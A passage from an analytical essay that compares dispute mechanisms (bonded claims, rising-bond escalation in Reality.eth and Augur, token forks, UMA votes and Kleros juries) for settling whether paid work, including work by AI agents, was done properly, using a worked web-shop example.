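where *F* is the cost of exposing an error and *e* is the estimated probability that one exists. Multiplying both sides by *e* gives *eB* > *F*, which means that the challenger's expected prize exceeds its cost. That is the condition for a challenger to enter. In their formula the challenger wins the whole bond, so with a $500 bond and a $20 check it holds when *e* is above 4 percent. But if all work were correct, *e* would be zero, and no bond, however large, would satisfy the condition. Challengers would leave and cheating would pay again. On these assumptions, the equilibrium has to include some cheating.

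The argument about the provider has a separate flaw. Shi and Joo use one symbol both for the chance that an error exists and for the chance that somebody challenges a bad result. They then reason that cheating is irrational because the provider's expected loss exceeds the cost of a challenge. But the provider would compare that loss with what it saves by cheating, not with the challenger's costs. If both probabilities are 5 percent, the provider's expected loss is $25 (5 percent of $500), which exceeds the $20 cost of a challenge, so the condition holds. Yet a provider who cheats earns $925 on average, against $600 for honest work.

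They also consider requiring a bond from the challenger, and add the expected loss of that bond to the cost of challenging. With a $500 counter-bond, an error would have to be more than 52 percent likely for a challenge to pay. This is too pessimistic if the challenger can check first and challenge only when it finds an error, as a sensible one would.

Shi and Joo are more convincing when they predict that better language models will make errors cheaper to expose. In the equilibrium above, cutting the cost of a check from $20 to $1 cuts the cheating rate from 8 percent to 0.4 percent. This may be the best argument for using bonded claims for agents' work, but it holds only if the cheap checker notices the faults and somebody can demonstrate them. Shi and Joo accept the second condition and would admit only tasks whose errors are practical to prove.

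### Paying for checks that find nothing

To address the problem of the vanishing challenger, they propose subsidizing some agents to investigate submissions whether or not they expect a profit. In the web shop example, the marketplace could pay for checks on a random 30 percent of jobs. This is above the 27 percent threshold, so cheating would never be profitable. The checks would cost an average of $6 per job. If a proper check costs $300 because somebody has to obtain ten phones, the average rises to $90 per job, which many clients would find hard to accept on a $1,000 order.

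A challenger who gets paid regardless of what it finds can also skip the check and report that the work is correct. Truebit, a 2017 design by Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner for moving heavy computation off Ethereum, deals with this by occasionally having a provider submit a wrong answer on purpose, without penalty, and paying a large prize to whoever exposes it. Challengers can't tell in advance which jobs contain a planted error, so they have a reason to check work even when nobody cheats. If 1 percent of jobs contain one and the prize is more than $2,000, a challenger who spends $20 checking each job makes a profit on average.

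This is no cheaper than a subsidy, because the prizes must cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing, but the money goes only to people who looked. A marketplace could also pay regular checkers and plant a few faults to see whether they do their job.

Before delivering the web shop, the provider could disable checkout on one phone and record a hash of a note describing the fault. Nobody could then dispute that it was a fault. However, checkers would learn to look for faults that are easy to plant, and it is hard to plant a disagreement about whether "mobile" includes tablets.

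### When the adjudicator errs

The analysis so far assumes that the adjudicator is always right. Suppose instead that it rules correctly with probability *a*, whether the work is good or bad, and that the winner of a dispute receives half of the loser's $500 bond.

An outsider who challenges wins $250 or loses $500, so challenging is profitable only if the outsider wins more than two-thirds of the time. If the adjudicator is right only 60 percent of the time, even an outsider who is certain that the shop is broken would lose money on average by challenging.

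A client who wins a challenge also gets the $1,000 back. It gains $1,250 if it wins and loses $500 if it doesn't, so a 29 percent chance of winning is enough to make a challenge profitable on average. Once *a* falls below 71 percent, a client who can keep a copy of the files can expect to profit from challenging good work. The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68 percent of already merged work. If an adjudicator accepted good work at that rate, challenging a good web shop would earn the client $60 on average.

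The table shows what the provider earns on average if the client challenges its claim.

| Adjudicator is right | Honest provider | Cheating provider |
|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | $763 | −$413 |
| 75% | $413 | −$63 |
| 60% | $150 | $200 |
| 50% | −$25 | $375 |

If verdicts are correct less than about 61 percent of the time, cheating is the better strategy. At 50 percent, the verdict doesn't depend on the work, so an honest provider gains nothing from the $400 it spends building the shop. It would do better to refuse the job, leaving only providers who cheat.

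Larger bonds help only if the adjudicator is right more than half the time, and even then they may not help enough. At 55 percent accuracy, the bonds would have to exceed $2,000 each for honest work to pay better than cheating. But with bonds that large, an honest provider would lose an average of $200 per job, so it wouldn't take the job. At 50 percent, no bond separates honest from dishonest providers. Posting a bond is then a bet on the adjudicator's verdict, and the people most willing to post one are those who can best predict that verdict. If the adjudicator is an AI judge that the provider can run privately beforehand, those people may not be the ones who did the best work.

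### Windows that close too soon

A challenge window has to be long enough for somebody to notice the problem. UMA's windows mostly run from 15 minutes to two days, which suits questions whose answers are already public. Faults in a web shop can take longer to appear. If a client has a 10 percent chance per day of noticing a broken checkout, the chance of noticing it within a three-day window is 27 percent, just enough to make honest work pay in the example above. With a two-hour window, the chance is less than 1 percent. Under ERC-8183, the window and any adjudication after it must also end before the job expires.

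Even an obvious error can go undisputed when the challenge window is short. In July 2025 the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18 to 1 at baseball, but Polymarket's market on the game paid out as if the Dodgers had won. Polymarket Guide's *Astros vs. Dodgers* puts the losses at more than $217,000, which Polymarket later refunded. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reported that UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of a dispute. At the usual bond, a disputer would have won $375.

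The difficulty was apparently noticing the proposal. Polymarket Guide's *The Market Resolution Process* lists four places where users could see one. The chat channel for ordinary users carried alerts but didn't link directly to the page for disputing proposals, and the market's own page showed the proposed answer in a section that most people overlooked. Challengers therefore have to watch for claims as well as check them. A client who ordered a single web shop knows roughly when to look, but a company whose agents order thousands of small jobs may not, and would need software that examines each delivery before the time to challenge it runs out.

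Longer windows also give people more time to make nuisance challenges. A competitor might want to delay the provider's payment, or a client might threaten a challenge to get a discount. If the adjudicator is always right, the client's threat is not very credible, because carrying it out costs the client $500. The threat is more credible if the adjudicator is right 75 percent of the time, because challenging good work then costs the client about $63 on average and the provider about $188. The provider may prefer to give a $100 discount. Raising the counter-bond discourages such threats, but it also prevents honest clients who can't afford the bond from challenging bad work.

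### Approved proposers

Bonds did not keep careless proposers away from Polymarket. Polymarket Guide's *Proposal* gives an example with a $2 reward and a $750 bond. If proposers lose the bond for every wrong answer, they must be right at least 99.7 percent of the time to break even. Polymarket Guide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that over three months in 2025, a group of 40 experienced addresses was 99.7 percent accurate, while everyone else was 85.8 percent accurate. With the example's reward and bond, the others would have lost an average of about $105 per proposal. Some may have hoped to profit from bets on the same markets, and others may not have calculated their expected losses.

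*UMIP-189* (Poettcker, July 2025) proposed a managed version of the oracle. It lets Polymarket choose who may propose answers, and adjust a request's bond and challenge window before anyone has answered it. Anyone can still dispute an answer. Enforcement began in September, and UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59 percent and disputes by 68 percent in the first month compared with August.

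Selection alone would produce about the same drop in incorrect proposals. The 40 addresses had made 96 percent of all proposals, so at the reported accuracies the other 4 percent of proposals accounted for roughly two-thirds of the errors. Comparing one month before with one month after gives only weak evidence, though, and dispute rates were already falling. In Nechepurenko's data, 2.6 percent of first proposals were disputed under the second version of Polymarket's standard contract, 0.8 percent under the next version, which had no approved list, and 0.3 percent under the managed oracle.

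UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* requires an address to have made at least five proposals in six months with an accuracy above 95 percent, so five correct answers are enough to qualify. If accuracy means agreement with the settled answer, an error that nobody disputed counts as a success. A marketplace for agents that copied this rule would risk listing providers who complete five $10 jobs honestly and then cheat on a $1,000 one. It would also need to keep some jobs open to unlisted providers, as Polymarket does, so that newcomers could build a record.

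The list also concentrates proposals among a few addresses. In November 2025, one address made 45 percent of the proposals in the managed oracle and five made 71 percent, according to Nechepurenko, who cautions that one owner may control several addresses. The 64 disputes that month came from 39 addresses.

Managers have other powers that affect anyone waiting for payment. OpenZeppelin found that an approved resolver must settle each request even after its window has closed without a dispute, and that the contracts set no deadline for this. In an agents' market, a provider whose claim nobody challenged could still be waiting for the operator to act. The auditors also found that bonds and windows set for individual requests stay in force when administrators later tighten the general limits. UMA's developers chose to correct such cases by hand.

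### Polymarket's record

Nechepurenko reconstructed 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes up to the end of November 2025, or about one dispute for every hundred proposals. The market has since grown. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 2,123,464 proposals and 4,334 disputes up to September 2026, or about one dispute for every 490 proposals. Requests that replace disputed ones tend to be disputed more often. In Nechepurenko's data, 253 of the 1,477 replacement requests drew a dispute, about 17 percent.

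A mechanism that almost never needs its adjudicator costs little to run. But disputes are rare both when nearly all claims are true and when hardly anyone checks them, so a low number of disputes doesn't show which is the case.

The accuracy figures have the same problem. Among settled cases in the managed oracle, first proposals matched the settled answer 99.76 percent of the time in September 2025, 99.83 percent in October and 99.90 percent in November. But an unchallenged proposal becomes the settled answer, so it matches automatically. The Dodgers' supposed victory would count as a match. A proposal can also match the final answer even though it was made before the event ended and broke the rules. Nechepurenko therefore does not treat agreement as a measure of accuracy.

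In the web shop equilibrium, providers cheat on 8 percent of jobs and the checker catches 27 percent of those, so challenges overturn about 2 percent of claims. An observer would see about 98 percent of claims match the final result, although only 92 percent were true.

Polymarket's true error rate is probably much lower than that, because many traders would lose money from a wrong answer and can easily check it. A web shop has only one client with a similar reason to object, and checking costs that client more. Both the dispute rate and the share of bad work that nobody challenges could easily be many times higher for agents' jobs. A marketplace could measure that share by auditing a random sample of unchallenged jobs. At $20 a check, 500 audits would cost $10,000 and estimate a 6 percent error rate to within about two percentage points. Audits done before the challenge windows closed would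 also serve as subsidized challenges.

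## Escalation by rising bonds, and forks as the last resort

A single-round bonded claim sends every challenge to an adjudicator, including disputes that one side would drop if continuing cost more. An escalation game lets the parties raise the bonds first. The latest answer stands until somebody puts a larger bond behind a different one. Each round raises the loser's loss, so a party who expects to lose has a reason to stop early, and many disputes should end before anyone pays a judge.

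### Ten doublings in Reality.eth

Edgar (2017) designed Reality.eth, a simple game of this kind. Somebody posts a question on the ledger, sets a timeout and names an arbitrator. Anyone can answer by posting a bond. According to Reality.eth's *White paper*, anyone can then replace or repeat the answer by posting at least double the last bond. Each new answer restarts the timer, and when it runs out, the latest answer becomes final. People who gave wrong answers lose their bonds to people who gave the right one.

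Suppose the question is whether a test purchase succeeds on all ten named phones, and the escrow pays out the $1,000 if the answer is yes. The timeout is one day. The provider answers yes with a $10 bond, the client answers no with $20, and neither gives in.

| Doublings | New bond | Standing answer | Provider has locked | Client has locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | Yes | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | $20 | No | $10 | $20 |
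| 2 | $40 | Yes | $50 | $20 |
| 3 | $80 | No | $50 | $100 |
| 4 | $160 | Yes | $210 | $100 |
| 5 | $320 | No | $210 | $420 |
| 6 | $640 | Yes | $850 | $420 |
| 7 | $1,280 | No | $850 | $1,700 |
| 8 | $2,560 | Yes | $3,410 | $1,700 |
| 9 | $5,120 | No | $3,410 | $6,820 |
| 10 | $10,240 | Yes | $13,650 | $6,820 |

The contract now holds $20,470 in bonds over a $1,000 job. If the client stops here, the provider recovers its $13,650 and wins the client's $6,820, a 50 percent return. The game can take 11 days if both sides always wait until the timer has almost run out.

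A low first bond makes it cheap to stall in the early rounds. Ten doublings from one cent raise the bond to only $10.24, but take as long as ten doublings from a higher bond. Reality.eth's *Contract Internals* lists a minimum bond among the settings for each question in version 3, so a client can prevent this.

Giving up early can be a poor choice because the $1,000 payment is at stake as well as the bonds. Suppose the client's $320 bond stands. If the provider stops, it loses the $210 it has locked. If it posts $640 and wins, it gains $420 in bonds and the payment, and if it loses, it is down $850. Assuming nobody raises again, posting is the better choice if the provider's chance of winning is above 28 percent. By the last row of the table, the payment is small compared with the bonds, and the same calculation gives 48 percent. A provider who thinks it is probably wrong may therefore keep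 raising for several rounds.

### Paying for a ruling

Until the answer is final, anyone can pay the arbitrator's fee, which freezes the game until the arbitrator rules. Suppose the fee is $300 and the latest bond is the provider's $640. The client can pay for a ruling instead of posting the next bond of $1,280. If the arbitrator finds for the client, the client wins the $850 the provider has posted in bonds, which more than covers the fee, and gets the $1,000 back from escrow.

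The arbitrator thus limits a rich party's ability to outbid a poor one, provided the poor one can afford the fee. Paying a $300 fee would not make sense for either side on a $10 job. The ruling can also be wrong. According to the white paper, people who post bonds are ultimately betting on how the arbitrator would rule, and Reality.eth leaves the problem of finding the truth to the arbitrator. Any contract that quotes a fee and returns an answer can be the arbitrator. *The Kleros-Realitio Oracle Explainer* describes using Kleros, a system of randomly drawn jurors covered in the next section, as the arbitrator.

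If the arbitrator overturns the standing answer, the credit goes to whoever paid for the ruling, even if someone else gave the right answer earlier with a smaller bond. Reality.eth's stated reason is that the earlier answer could have come from a second address belonging to the person who lied. For example, a provider with a broken shop could answer no from a second address and then yes from its own. If the arbitrator ruled no and credited the second address, the provider would get back the money it was supposed to lose for lying.

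### Augur's bond formula

Augur, a prediction market that opened on Ethereum in 2018, uses rising bonds without an outside arbitrator. Peterson, Krug and colleagues (2019), in *Augur*, set out its second version. People report and dispute answers by staking Augur's own token, REP. A reporter named in advance gives the first answer. To replace the standing answer with another one, disputers must together post

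*B* = 2*A* − 3*S*,

where *A* is the total stake on all answers so far and *S* is the stake already on the answer they favor. The table applies this to the web shop, with a first report worth $10.

| Round | Dispute bond | Stake on "completed" | Stake on "not completed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | | $10 | $0 |
| 1 | 2 × 10 − 3 × 0 = $20 | $10 | $20 |
| 2 | 2 × 30 − 3 × 10 = $30 | $40 | $20 |
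| 3 | 2 × 60 − 3 × 20 = $60 | $40 | $80 |
| 4 | 2 × 120 − 3 × 40 = $120 | $160 | $80 |

The formula looks arbitrary until one adds up the stake behind the new answer:

*S* + *B* = *S* + 2*A* − 3*S* = 2(*A* − *S*).

*A* − *S* is the stake on all the other answers, so the new answer always has exactly twice as much stake as the rest combined. If it survives the next round, the backers of the other answers lose their stake, *L*. Augur burns (destroys) 20 percent of it and divides the remaining 0.8*L* among the winners, who staked 2*L*, for a return of 0.8*L* / 2*L*, or 40 percent. In the table, if nobody disputes "completed" after round 4, the other side loses $80, Augur burns $16, and the backers of "completed" earn $64 on their $160 stake.

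Without the burn, the return would be 50 percent, as in Reality.eth. With it, a provider who disputes its own claim from a second address always loses something. The rule also covers a third answer, "invalid". After round 4, somebody who thinks the criteria are too vague to apply could propose it, but would need a $480 bond because nobody has staked on that answer yet.

Large disputes move more slowly because once a bond exceeds 0.02 percent of all REP, the next round can't begin until a new weekly window starts. Peterson and colleagues added these pauses because they feared that honest people who knew the right answer might run out of time to raise the money.

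### When one side is richer

Suppose the client is right but has only $2,000 for bonds, while the provider has $50,000. Under Reality.eth's rules, the client can afford bonds of $20, $80, $320 and $1,280. The provider then posts $2,560, and the client can't post the $5,120 needed to reply. The bidding stops because the client has run out of money, so the final bond is little evidence about the checkout.

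Defenders of rising bonds reply that the client doesn't have to post every bond itself. Anyone can repeat its answer with a higher bond, and Reality.eth pays them to. If an outsider posts the $5,120 and nobody tops it, the outsider wins the provider's $2,560 and gives the client $1,280 of it as a "takeover fee", which matches the client's last bond. The outsider makes $1,280, or 25 percent, possibly within a day. The client recovers its own bonds and gains $2,130. If the provider raises again, it only increases what the honest side can win. Augur lets many people fill one bond together, for a return of 40 percent whichever round they join.

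This is a good reply when the truth is easy to establish. The outsider gains $1,280 by winning and loses $5,120 by losing, so joining pays only if the chance of winning exceeds 80 percent, compared with 71 percent in Augur. Many people could be that sure about a baseball score. If the dispute is over whether "mobile" includes tablets, an outsider who gives the client a 60 percent chance would lose $1,280 on average by joining, and should stay out. The provider then wins with its $2,560 bond unless the client pays for a ruling. An arbitrator who is right only 75 percent of the time would keep outsiders away even from a clear case, as an unreliable arbitrator does with single-round bonds.

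Outsiders also have to be paid for checking the work. A quarter of an $80 bond is $20, which just covers a cheap check. For a $300 check on ten phones, the bond must exceed $1,200 before an outsider can profit, so the client in the example has to fund the first $420 itself. An honest client with $100 might never reach the round where outsiders can profit from helping.

Somebody must also notice the false answer before the timer runs out. According to the white paper, an attacker could flood the system with correctly answered questions to hide the wrong ones. An attacker who answers its own questions gets the reward back, so Reality.eth lets the arbitrator charge a fee for each question. A marketplace for agents would need a similar fee, because without one a provider could cheaply order thousands of trivial jobs from itself.

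When a question has many possible answers, checkers may be reluctant to challenge a wrong one. Suppose the contract pays $100 for each phone on which checkout works, and the provider claims ten. A checker who finds eight can be certain that ten is wrong and still hesitate to post a bond on eight, because the final answer might be seven. Splitting the question into ten yes-or-no questions would avoid this but could lead to as many as ten disputes.

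The provider may even control the evidence. Peterson and colleagues imagine a market whose creator names her own website as the official source and changes it after every round, so that some honest reporters lose money whatever the result. A provider who hosts the web shop could likewise repair and break the checkout between rounds. The parties can prevent this by basing the disputed question on a fixed copy of the code, identified by its hash, which testers run themselves.

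### Splitting the token

Augur has no arbitrator, so if both sides keep raising their bonds, the last resort is a fork, in which the token splits into rival versions and holders choose between them. *Get the facts, hard-fork all the things* cites the 2016 theft from The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, as a precedent. The fund's code had no way to distinguish a theft from a legitimate withdrawal, but people recognized the theft and adopted a version of Ethereum's ledger that undid it. Those who objected kept using the old version.

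In Augur, a dispute bond of at least 2.5 percent of all REP, Augur's token, starts a fork (275,000 of 11 million REP). Bonds reach this level within 20 rounds, even from the smallest permitted first report of 0.35 REP. Augur then creates a separate "universe" for each possible answer, and holders have 60 days to irreversibly exchange their tokens for those of one universe. The answer whose universe attracts the most tokens wins, and nobody can dispute it. The fork ends sooner if more than half of all tokens move to one universe.

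Holders who do nothing lose the use of their tokens. CryptoGlobe's *An Overview of the Main Features of Augur Version 2* (2019) gives the reason for this harsh rule. If a 5 percent bonus were the only incentive to take part and drew just 10 percent of the tokens, a coalition with 5.1 percent of all tokens could decide the outcome.

Peterson and colleagues expect REP in the false universe to become worthless. REP earns its holders fees only when people trade, and traders won't bet in a universe whose reporters have lied. Nobody will pay much for a token that earns nothing, so an attacker who moves tokens to the false universe destroys their value. If holders of half the tokens choose the true universe, the attacker must sacrifice the other half to win.

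The possible gain is all the money in unsettled markets, plus the money in outside markets that copy Augur's results. Peterson and colleagues allow for copies half as large as Augur's own markets. If *I* is the money in Augur's markets and *M* is the total value of the tokens, an attack loses money when

1.5*I* < 0.5*M*, or *M* > 3*I*.

Byerly (2026), in *Augur (REP) Trading 7.5% Lower Over Last 7 Days*, put the price of REP at about $0.88 in early June 2026, which makes 11 million tokens worth $9.7 million. By the formula, they could secure $3.2 million, or 3,200 web shops under way at once. Augur aims for five times *I* to leave a margin, which lowers the limit to about 1,900 shops.

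The price may be a poor guide to how much REP honest participants could buy in time. Ryder (2026), in *Augur (REP) 1-Day Volume Hits $707.33*, reported trading later that month worth about 860 tokens in a day. At that rate, buying 275,000 would take most of a year. The honest side would have to consist of people who already owned REP, so it matters more that they pay attention.

The argument also requires people to agree on which version is false. Peterson and colleagues recall a bet on whether North Korea would fire a missile beyond its airspace by the end of July 2006. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which had not given it, and the betting site TradeSports decided that the condition had not been met. Peterson and colleagues concede that in such a case more than one version of REP could keep some value. "Work on mobile" has the same problem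 if the parties never settled whether it includes tablets. The white paper's remedy is to report ambiguous questions as invalid, which pays all possible answers equally. For the web shop, this would split the escrow evenly.

### The Moon Fork

Nobody had forced such a fork when Augur's revival began in 2025. By then the platform had no active markets, and a new organization, the Lituus Foundation, had taken over its development. Omelchenko reports in *REP Jumps 50% in a Week as Dev Gets Community Support* that Micah Zoltu, who co-wrote the white paper, had raised 200,000 REP by October 2025 to attack the system, from contributors who expected to lose their tokens. Zoltu wanted to see the mechanism work and to weed out holders who had stopped paying attention.

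The sum fits the bond formula. If the honest side posts the final 275,000 REP bond, the false side has already staked two-thirds of that amount, about 183,000 REP.

Augur's *Phase 1* describes an eight-week game in 2026 in which holders staked against the attacker, and Coindar's *Augur (REP) Feed* gave 4 June as the expected date of the fork. The disputed market concerned NASA's Artemis II mission to the Moon, hence the name Moon Fork, according to The Defiant's *Augur Unveils Augur Lituus To Solve Prediction Markets’ Biggest Unanswered Question*. In late August, Staking Rewards' *AUGUR Staking* listed the token as REPV2_YES_1 at $0.89. The name suggests that the "yes" version survived and kept its price, though a listing doesn't show how many tokens moved to that version.

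This was only partly the test under real economic pressure that The Defiant's syndicated article describes. The holders risked real tokens, and the software had to work. But the attack was announced months ahead, its backers had agreed to lose, and anyone could look up what had happened to a Moon mission. It was a useful drill, but it offers little evidence about how a dispute over a web shop would go.

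The foundation is planning a successor, Augur Lituus. Augur says any application could pay Lituus a fee to settle any well-specified question, so an agents' escrow could in principle use it. After a fork, Lituus would create and auction replacement tokens, so an attacker would have to buy control twice. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports an estimated attack cost of 134 percent of the tokens' total value, up from 92 percent. At the January 2026 token price of $0.78, the cost would rise from about $7.9 million to $11.5 million. Both percentages are well above the 50 percent in the 2019 formula, so the two papers evidently count the cost differently.

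### EigenLayer's version

EigenLayer is a system in which people stake tokens to guarantee digital services and lose them for misconduct. Its developer, Eigen Labs, wanted a way to punish faults that code can't check. If stakers report that a bitcoin costs one dollar, a smart contract can't detect the error, but any observer can. A majority vote could punish the liars, but a dishonest majority could also use it to punish the honest minority. Eigen Labs therefore proposed a token called EIGEN that users could fork. Those who agreed that some stakers had lied could adopt a version of the token without the liars' stakes.

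Eigen Labs divides faults into three kinds. Code can prove some, such as signing two contradictory records. Others are "intersubjective", meaning that any two reasonable and observant people would agree on them. The rest are visible only to the victim, and Eigen Labs accepts that no fork can punish these. A fault in the web shop could be of any kind. A program can detect a wrong total in the cart, and anybody can see that the checkout fails on every phone. If the checkout failed once on the client's phone and worked by the next morning, only the client knows that it failed.

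People can check some faults of the second kind, such as a false bitcoin price, months later, but others leave no trace, so somebody has to be watching when they occur. Eigen Labs also wants people to settle the rules before a dispute starts. If too much is still open by then, observers may split over which version is right, which it calls intersubjective collapse. Detailed acceptance criteria in an agent's contract serve the same purpose.

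CoinDesk's *The Protocol* (2024) pointed out that the forking system was unfinished when Eigen Labs announced the token. Eigen Labs' *EigenCloud Whitepaper* (2025) still relied on the token's "forkability" and named verifiable AI agents among its uses. Augur's drill, however, is better evidence of how people behave in a fork.

### Forking over a $1,000 job

If a dispute over the web shop started at $10 in Augur and neither side gave up, it would reach a fork in round 15. At the June price, one side would have locked about $328,000 in REP and the other $164,000. If the case followed the schedule of the Moon Fork, it would take almost four months. All other disputes would pause for up to 60 days, and every holder of REP would have to study the shop or go along with the majority. Augur can handle only one fork at a time, so it could settle about six such cases a year.

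Peterson and colleagues would answer that the fork never has to happen, because everyone can foresee how it would end, so liars give up early and honest disputers collect their 40 percent. But this works only if people in the early rounds trust that others will fund the later ones. Someone who stakes $30 on the truth in round 2 is relying on strangers to put up $120, $480 and $1,920 in later rounds if the other side keeps raising. Each stranger can check the facts of a Moon mission in a minute, but in a dispute over a web shop, each would have to test the phones or trust the people who staked before them. If holders are known not to dispute $1,000 cases, a provider prepared to lock up a few thousand dollars can win with a false claim.

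A fork is more credible as a threat against the judges. If jurors took bribes in 500 cases and diverted $500,000, holders would have a pattern to examine instead of one checkout, and the sum would justify the trouble of forking. An agents' marketplace could let a jury or an AI judge decide disputes over individual jobs and reserve the fork for misconduct on that scale, although the client who lost the first $1,000 might still never get it back.

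### Private work

The web shop is open to the public, but much of the work companies order from agents is private, such as an analysis of a planned takeover, a repair to internal software, or a summary of patients' records. Token holders can't tell whether such work meets its criteria unless the client publishes it, and the client may prefer losing $1,000 to doing that.

The argument that the false version's tokens become worthless depends on future users being able to see that its backers lied. If users can't inspect the work, they can't tell which version is false and have no reason to avoid it. Each holder's safest choice is then whichever version others seem likely to choose, which may be the one backed by the larger bonds or by the better-known party.

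The parties could agree on tests whose results they can publish without revealing the work. For the internal software, they might name 50 checks in the contract and publish only how many passed, using attested hardware to show that the checks ran. For the parts of the job that a program can't test, they could show the work to a few jurors bound to secrecy, but token holders would then have to trust the jurors' account and could not correct them if they lied.

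## Votes by staked token holders and drawn juries

When neither side will raise its bond, somebody has to look at the web shop and decide. UMA, whose oracle settles Polymarket's questions, puts disputes to a vote of everyone who has staked its token. Kleros draws a few jurors at random from the people who have staked Kleros's token. Neither system's contract can check whether a vote is correct, so it pays voters according to how the other voters voted.

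### Paying voters to agree

The game theorist Thomas Schelling posed the problem of meeting a stranger in New York without being able to agree on a time or place. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. People choose it because they expect others to choose it, which makes it a Schelling point. *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2* (Lesaege, George and Ast, 2021) traces Kleros's design to SchellingCoin, a proposal by Ethereum's founder Vitalik Buterin that applies this idea to questions of fact. Coin holders vote in secret on, for example, whether it rained in Paris this morning. Those in the majority gain 10 percent of their coins, and everyone else loses 10 percent.

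Suppose the question is whether a test purchase succeeds on all ten named phones. It fails on one, so the true answer is "not completed". A voter with $100 in coins faces these payoffs:

| | Most others vote "not completed" | Most others vote "completed" |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "not completed" | +$10 | −$10 |
| Vote "completed" | −$10 | +$10 |

The table would look the same if all ten phones worked. Truthful voting is an equilibrium, because each voter does best by voting truthfully if everyone expects a truthful majority. Voting "completed" regardless of the truth is also an equilibrium, and so is any other habit that voters expect of one another, such as siding with the client or with the better-known company. A voter who has watched the checkout fail still does best by voting "completed" if most others probably will.

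Oxford Law Blogs (2026) pointed out that Kleros gives jurors an incentive to think about what the other jurors think. Kleros answered a similar charge in Cyberjustice's *Kleros* by arguing that its jurors weigh evidence under shared norms, so they should be able to recognize the fairer option independently. That is plausible when the fair answer is easier to find than any other answer the jurors could agree on.

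Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2026), in *SoK: Market Microstructure for Decentralized Prediction Markets*, found that researchers have largely neglected formal proofs for the voting schemes now in use. Other schemes have proofs that honest reporting pays, but almost nobody uses these schemes. They are complex to run, one person can exploit them by voting under many identities, and they can fail when the voters all rely on the same source.

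### UMA's two-day vote

UMA calls its vote the Data Verification Mechanism. For the first 24 hours, each voter submits a single hash made from their vote and a random number, so they can't change the vote later and others can't see it yet. Over the next 24 hours, voters reveal both, and the contract checks them against the hash. According to UMA's *DVM 2.0*, a verdict needs at least 5 million voting tokens, and 65 percent of all staked tokens must back the same answer. A vote that misses either threshold "rolls" into the next round, and UMA's rules allow it to be deleted after four rolls.

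Suppose people have staked 20 million tokens worth $1 each. Holders of 14 million vote "not completed", holders of 4 million vote "completed", and the rest forget to vote. The 14 million are 70 percent of the stake, so the verdict stands. The contract takes 0.1 percent from everyone who voted the other way or missed the vote, 6,000 tokens in all, and divides them among the majority. A voter with a $10,000 stake gains $4.29 if they are in the majority and loses $10 if they aren't.

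UMA also pays every staker a steady reward, however they vote. It set the penalty so that a staker who is always wrong or absent would lose roughly as much as they earn from that reward. The penalty is enough to make voters look up a baseball score, but not enough to justify much work. If checking a claim costs $20 and raises a voter's chance of matching the majority from 50 percent to 100, it is worthwhile only for a voter with more than $28,000 staked.

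The 65 percent threshold makes it harder to force a false verdict but easier to block any verdict. Anyone who controls more than 35 percent of the stake can keep a vote rolling over until it is deleted, after about eight days, and the escrow then receives no verdict. In a plain ERC-8183 job the client would eventually get a refund, so a client with allies among the large stakers could win by blocking the verdict.

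### When corruption pays

UMA's developers assume that somebody can always buy control of the vote, and ask only whether it would pay. The condition that UMA set out for its first version is

cost of corruption > profit from corruption.

To control the vote, an attacker had to buy 51 percent of the tokens that took part in votes. The same tokens decided every contract that relied on the vote, so the attacker could gain from all of them. To make an attack unprofitable, the participating tokens therefore had to be worth more than twice the total possible gain.

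With 20 million tokens at $1, control costs about $10 million. That is more than an attacker could take from a marketplace with $5 million in escrow for 5,000 web shops under way, or from a prediction market with $8 million at stake. But if both use the same token, the total is $13 million, so an attacker could profit from buying control, and the marketplace becomes unsafe because of an unrelated contract.

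The sum somewhat overstates the danger for agents' jobs, because an attacker gains only from jobs in which it is a party or can sell the verdict to a party. But one company can be a party to thousands of jobs by running thousands of agents. It could take 5,000 jobs and deliver a worthless template for each.

Nobody can be sure what the sum is, either. UMA wanted each contract to register and report its own figure, but its *Known Issues* concedes that an unregistered contract can read the published results, which it calls parasitic usage. One proposed remedy was to disguise the results. In the example, two parties have $100 in escrow and should get $50 each, but a friend of one has secretly added $50 for her. An outsider who sees payouts of $100 and $50 would infer the wrong split. UMA warned that the extra cryptography is costly and could let attackers clog the vote.

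In the current version, stakers must wait a week before they can withdraw their tokens. UMA argues that after a corrupt verdict the price would fall before the attackers could sell. Attackers now need 65 percent of the votes, or 13 million tokens in the example. If the price halves, they lose $6.5 million, and if it falls by 5 percent, they lose $650,000. A false verdict on one $1,000 web shop might not move the price at all, because few people would hear of it and fewer could tell that it was false. Attackers may not even have to buy tokens. Rahman and colleagues count 13 wallets that together hold over 65 percent of the votes. The condition protects best against large, visible thefts, but agents' jobs are mostly small and obscure.

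### Drawn jurors in Kleros

Kleros asks three jurors to examine a web shop, because having every token holder examine every shop would be wasteful. In an example from Lesaege and colleagues, Alice, an entrepreneur in France, hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website and finds the quality poor. The contract names Kleros as arbitrator, specifies a court and lists the possible rulings: refund Alice, pay Bob, or give Bob another week.

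To serve as jurors on Kleros, people stake its token, PNK, in courts that match their skills, such as one for website quality. The contract draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their stakes, and one person can fill two seats and so cast two votes. If Kleros limited each address to one vote, a large holder could get around the limit by splitting its tokens among many addresses. In *Accord*, Schuh (2026) proposes a similar jury system for the Solana blockchain that allows each address only one seat per round, but concedes that one person can hold several addresses.

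Suppose each juror's fee is $25 and the penalty for a losing vote is $100. Two jurors vote "not completed" and one votes "completed". If nobody appeals, the two in the majority share the $75 in fees and the third juror's $100 penalty, for $87.50 each. If an appeal reverses the verdict, the third juror collects the $75 in fees and the other two jurors' penalties, $275 in all. Lesaege and colleagues call this the "lone voice of reason" effect. Because the final verdict decides the payments in every round, jurors in the first round have to predict what a later and larger panel would decide.

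The fee and the penalty have to make careful work pay better than guessing. Let *f* be the fee, *D* the penalty, *M* the number of jurors and *e* the cost of examining a case. Let *p* be the chance that a careful juror finds the winning answer. If the other jurors are careful and err independently, a careful juror earns on average

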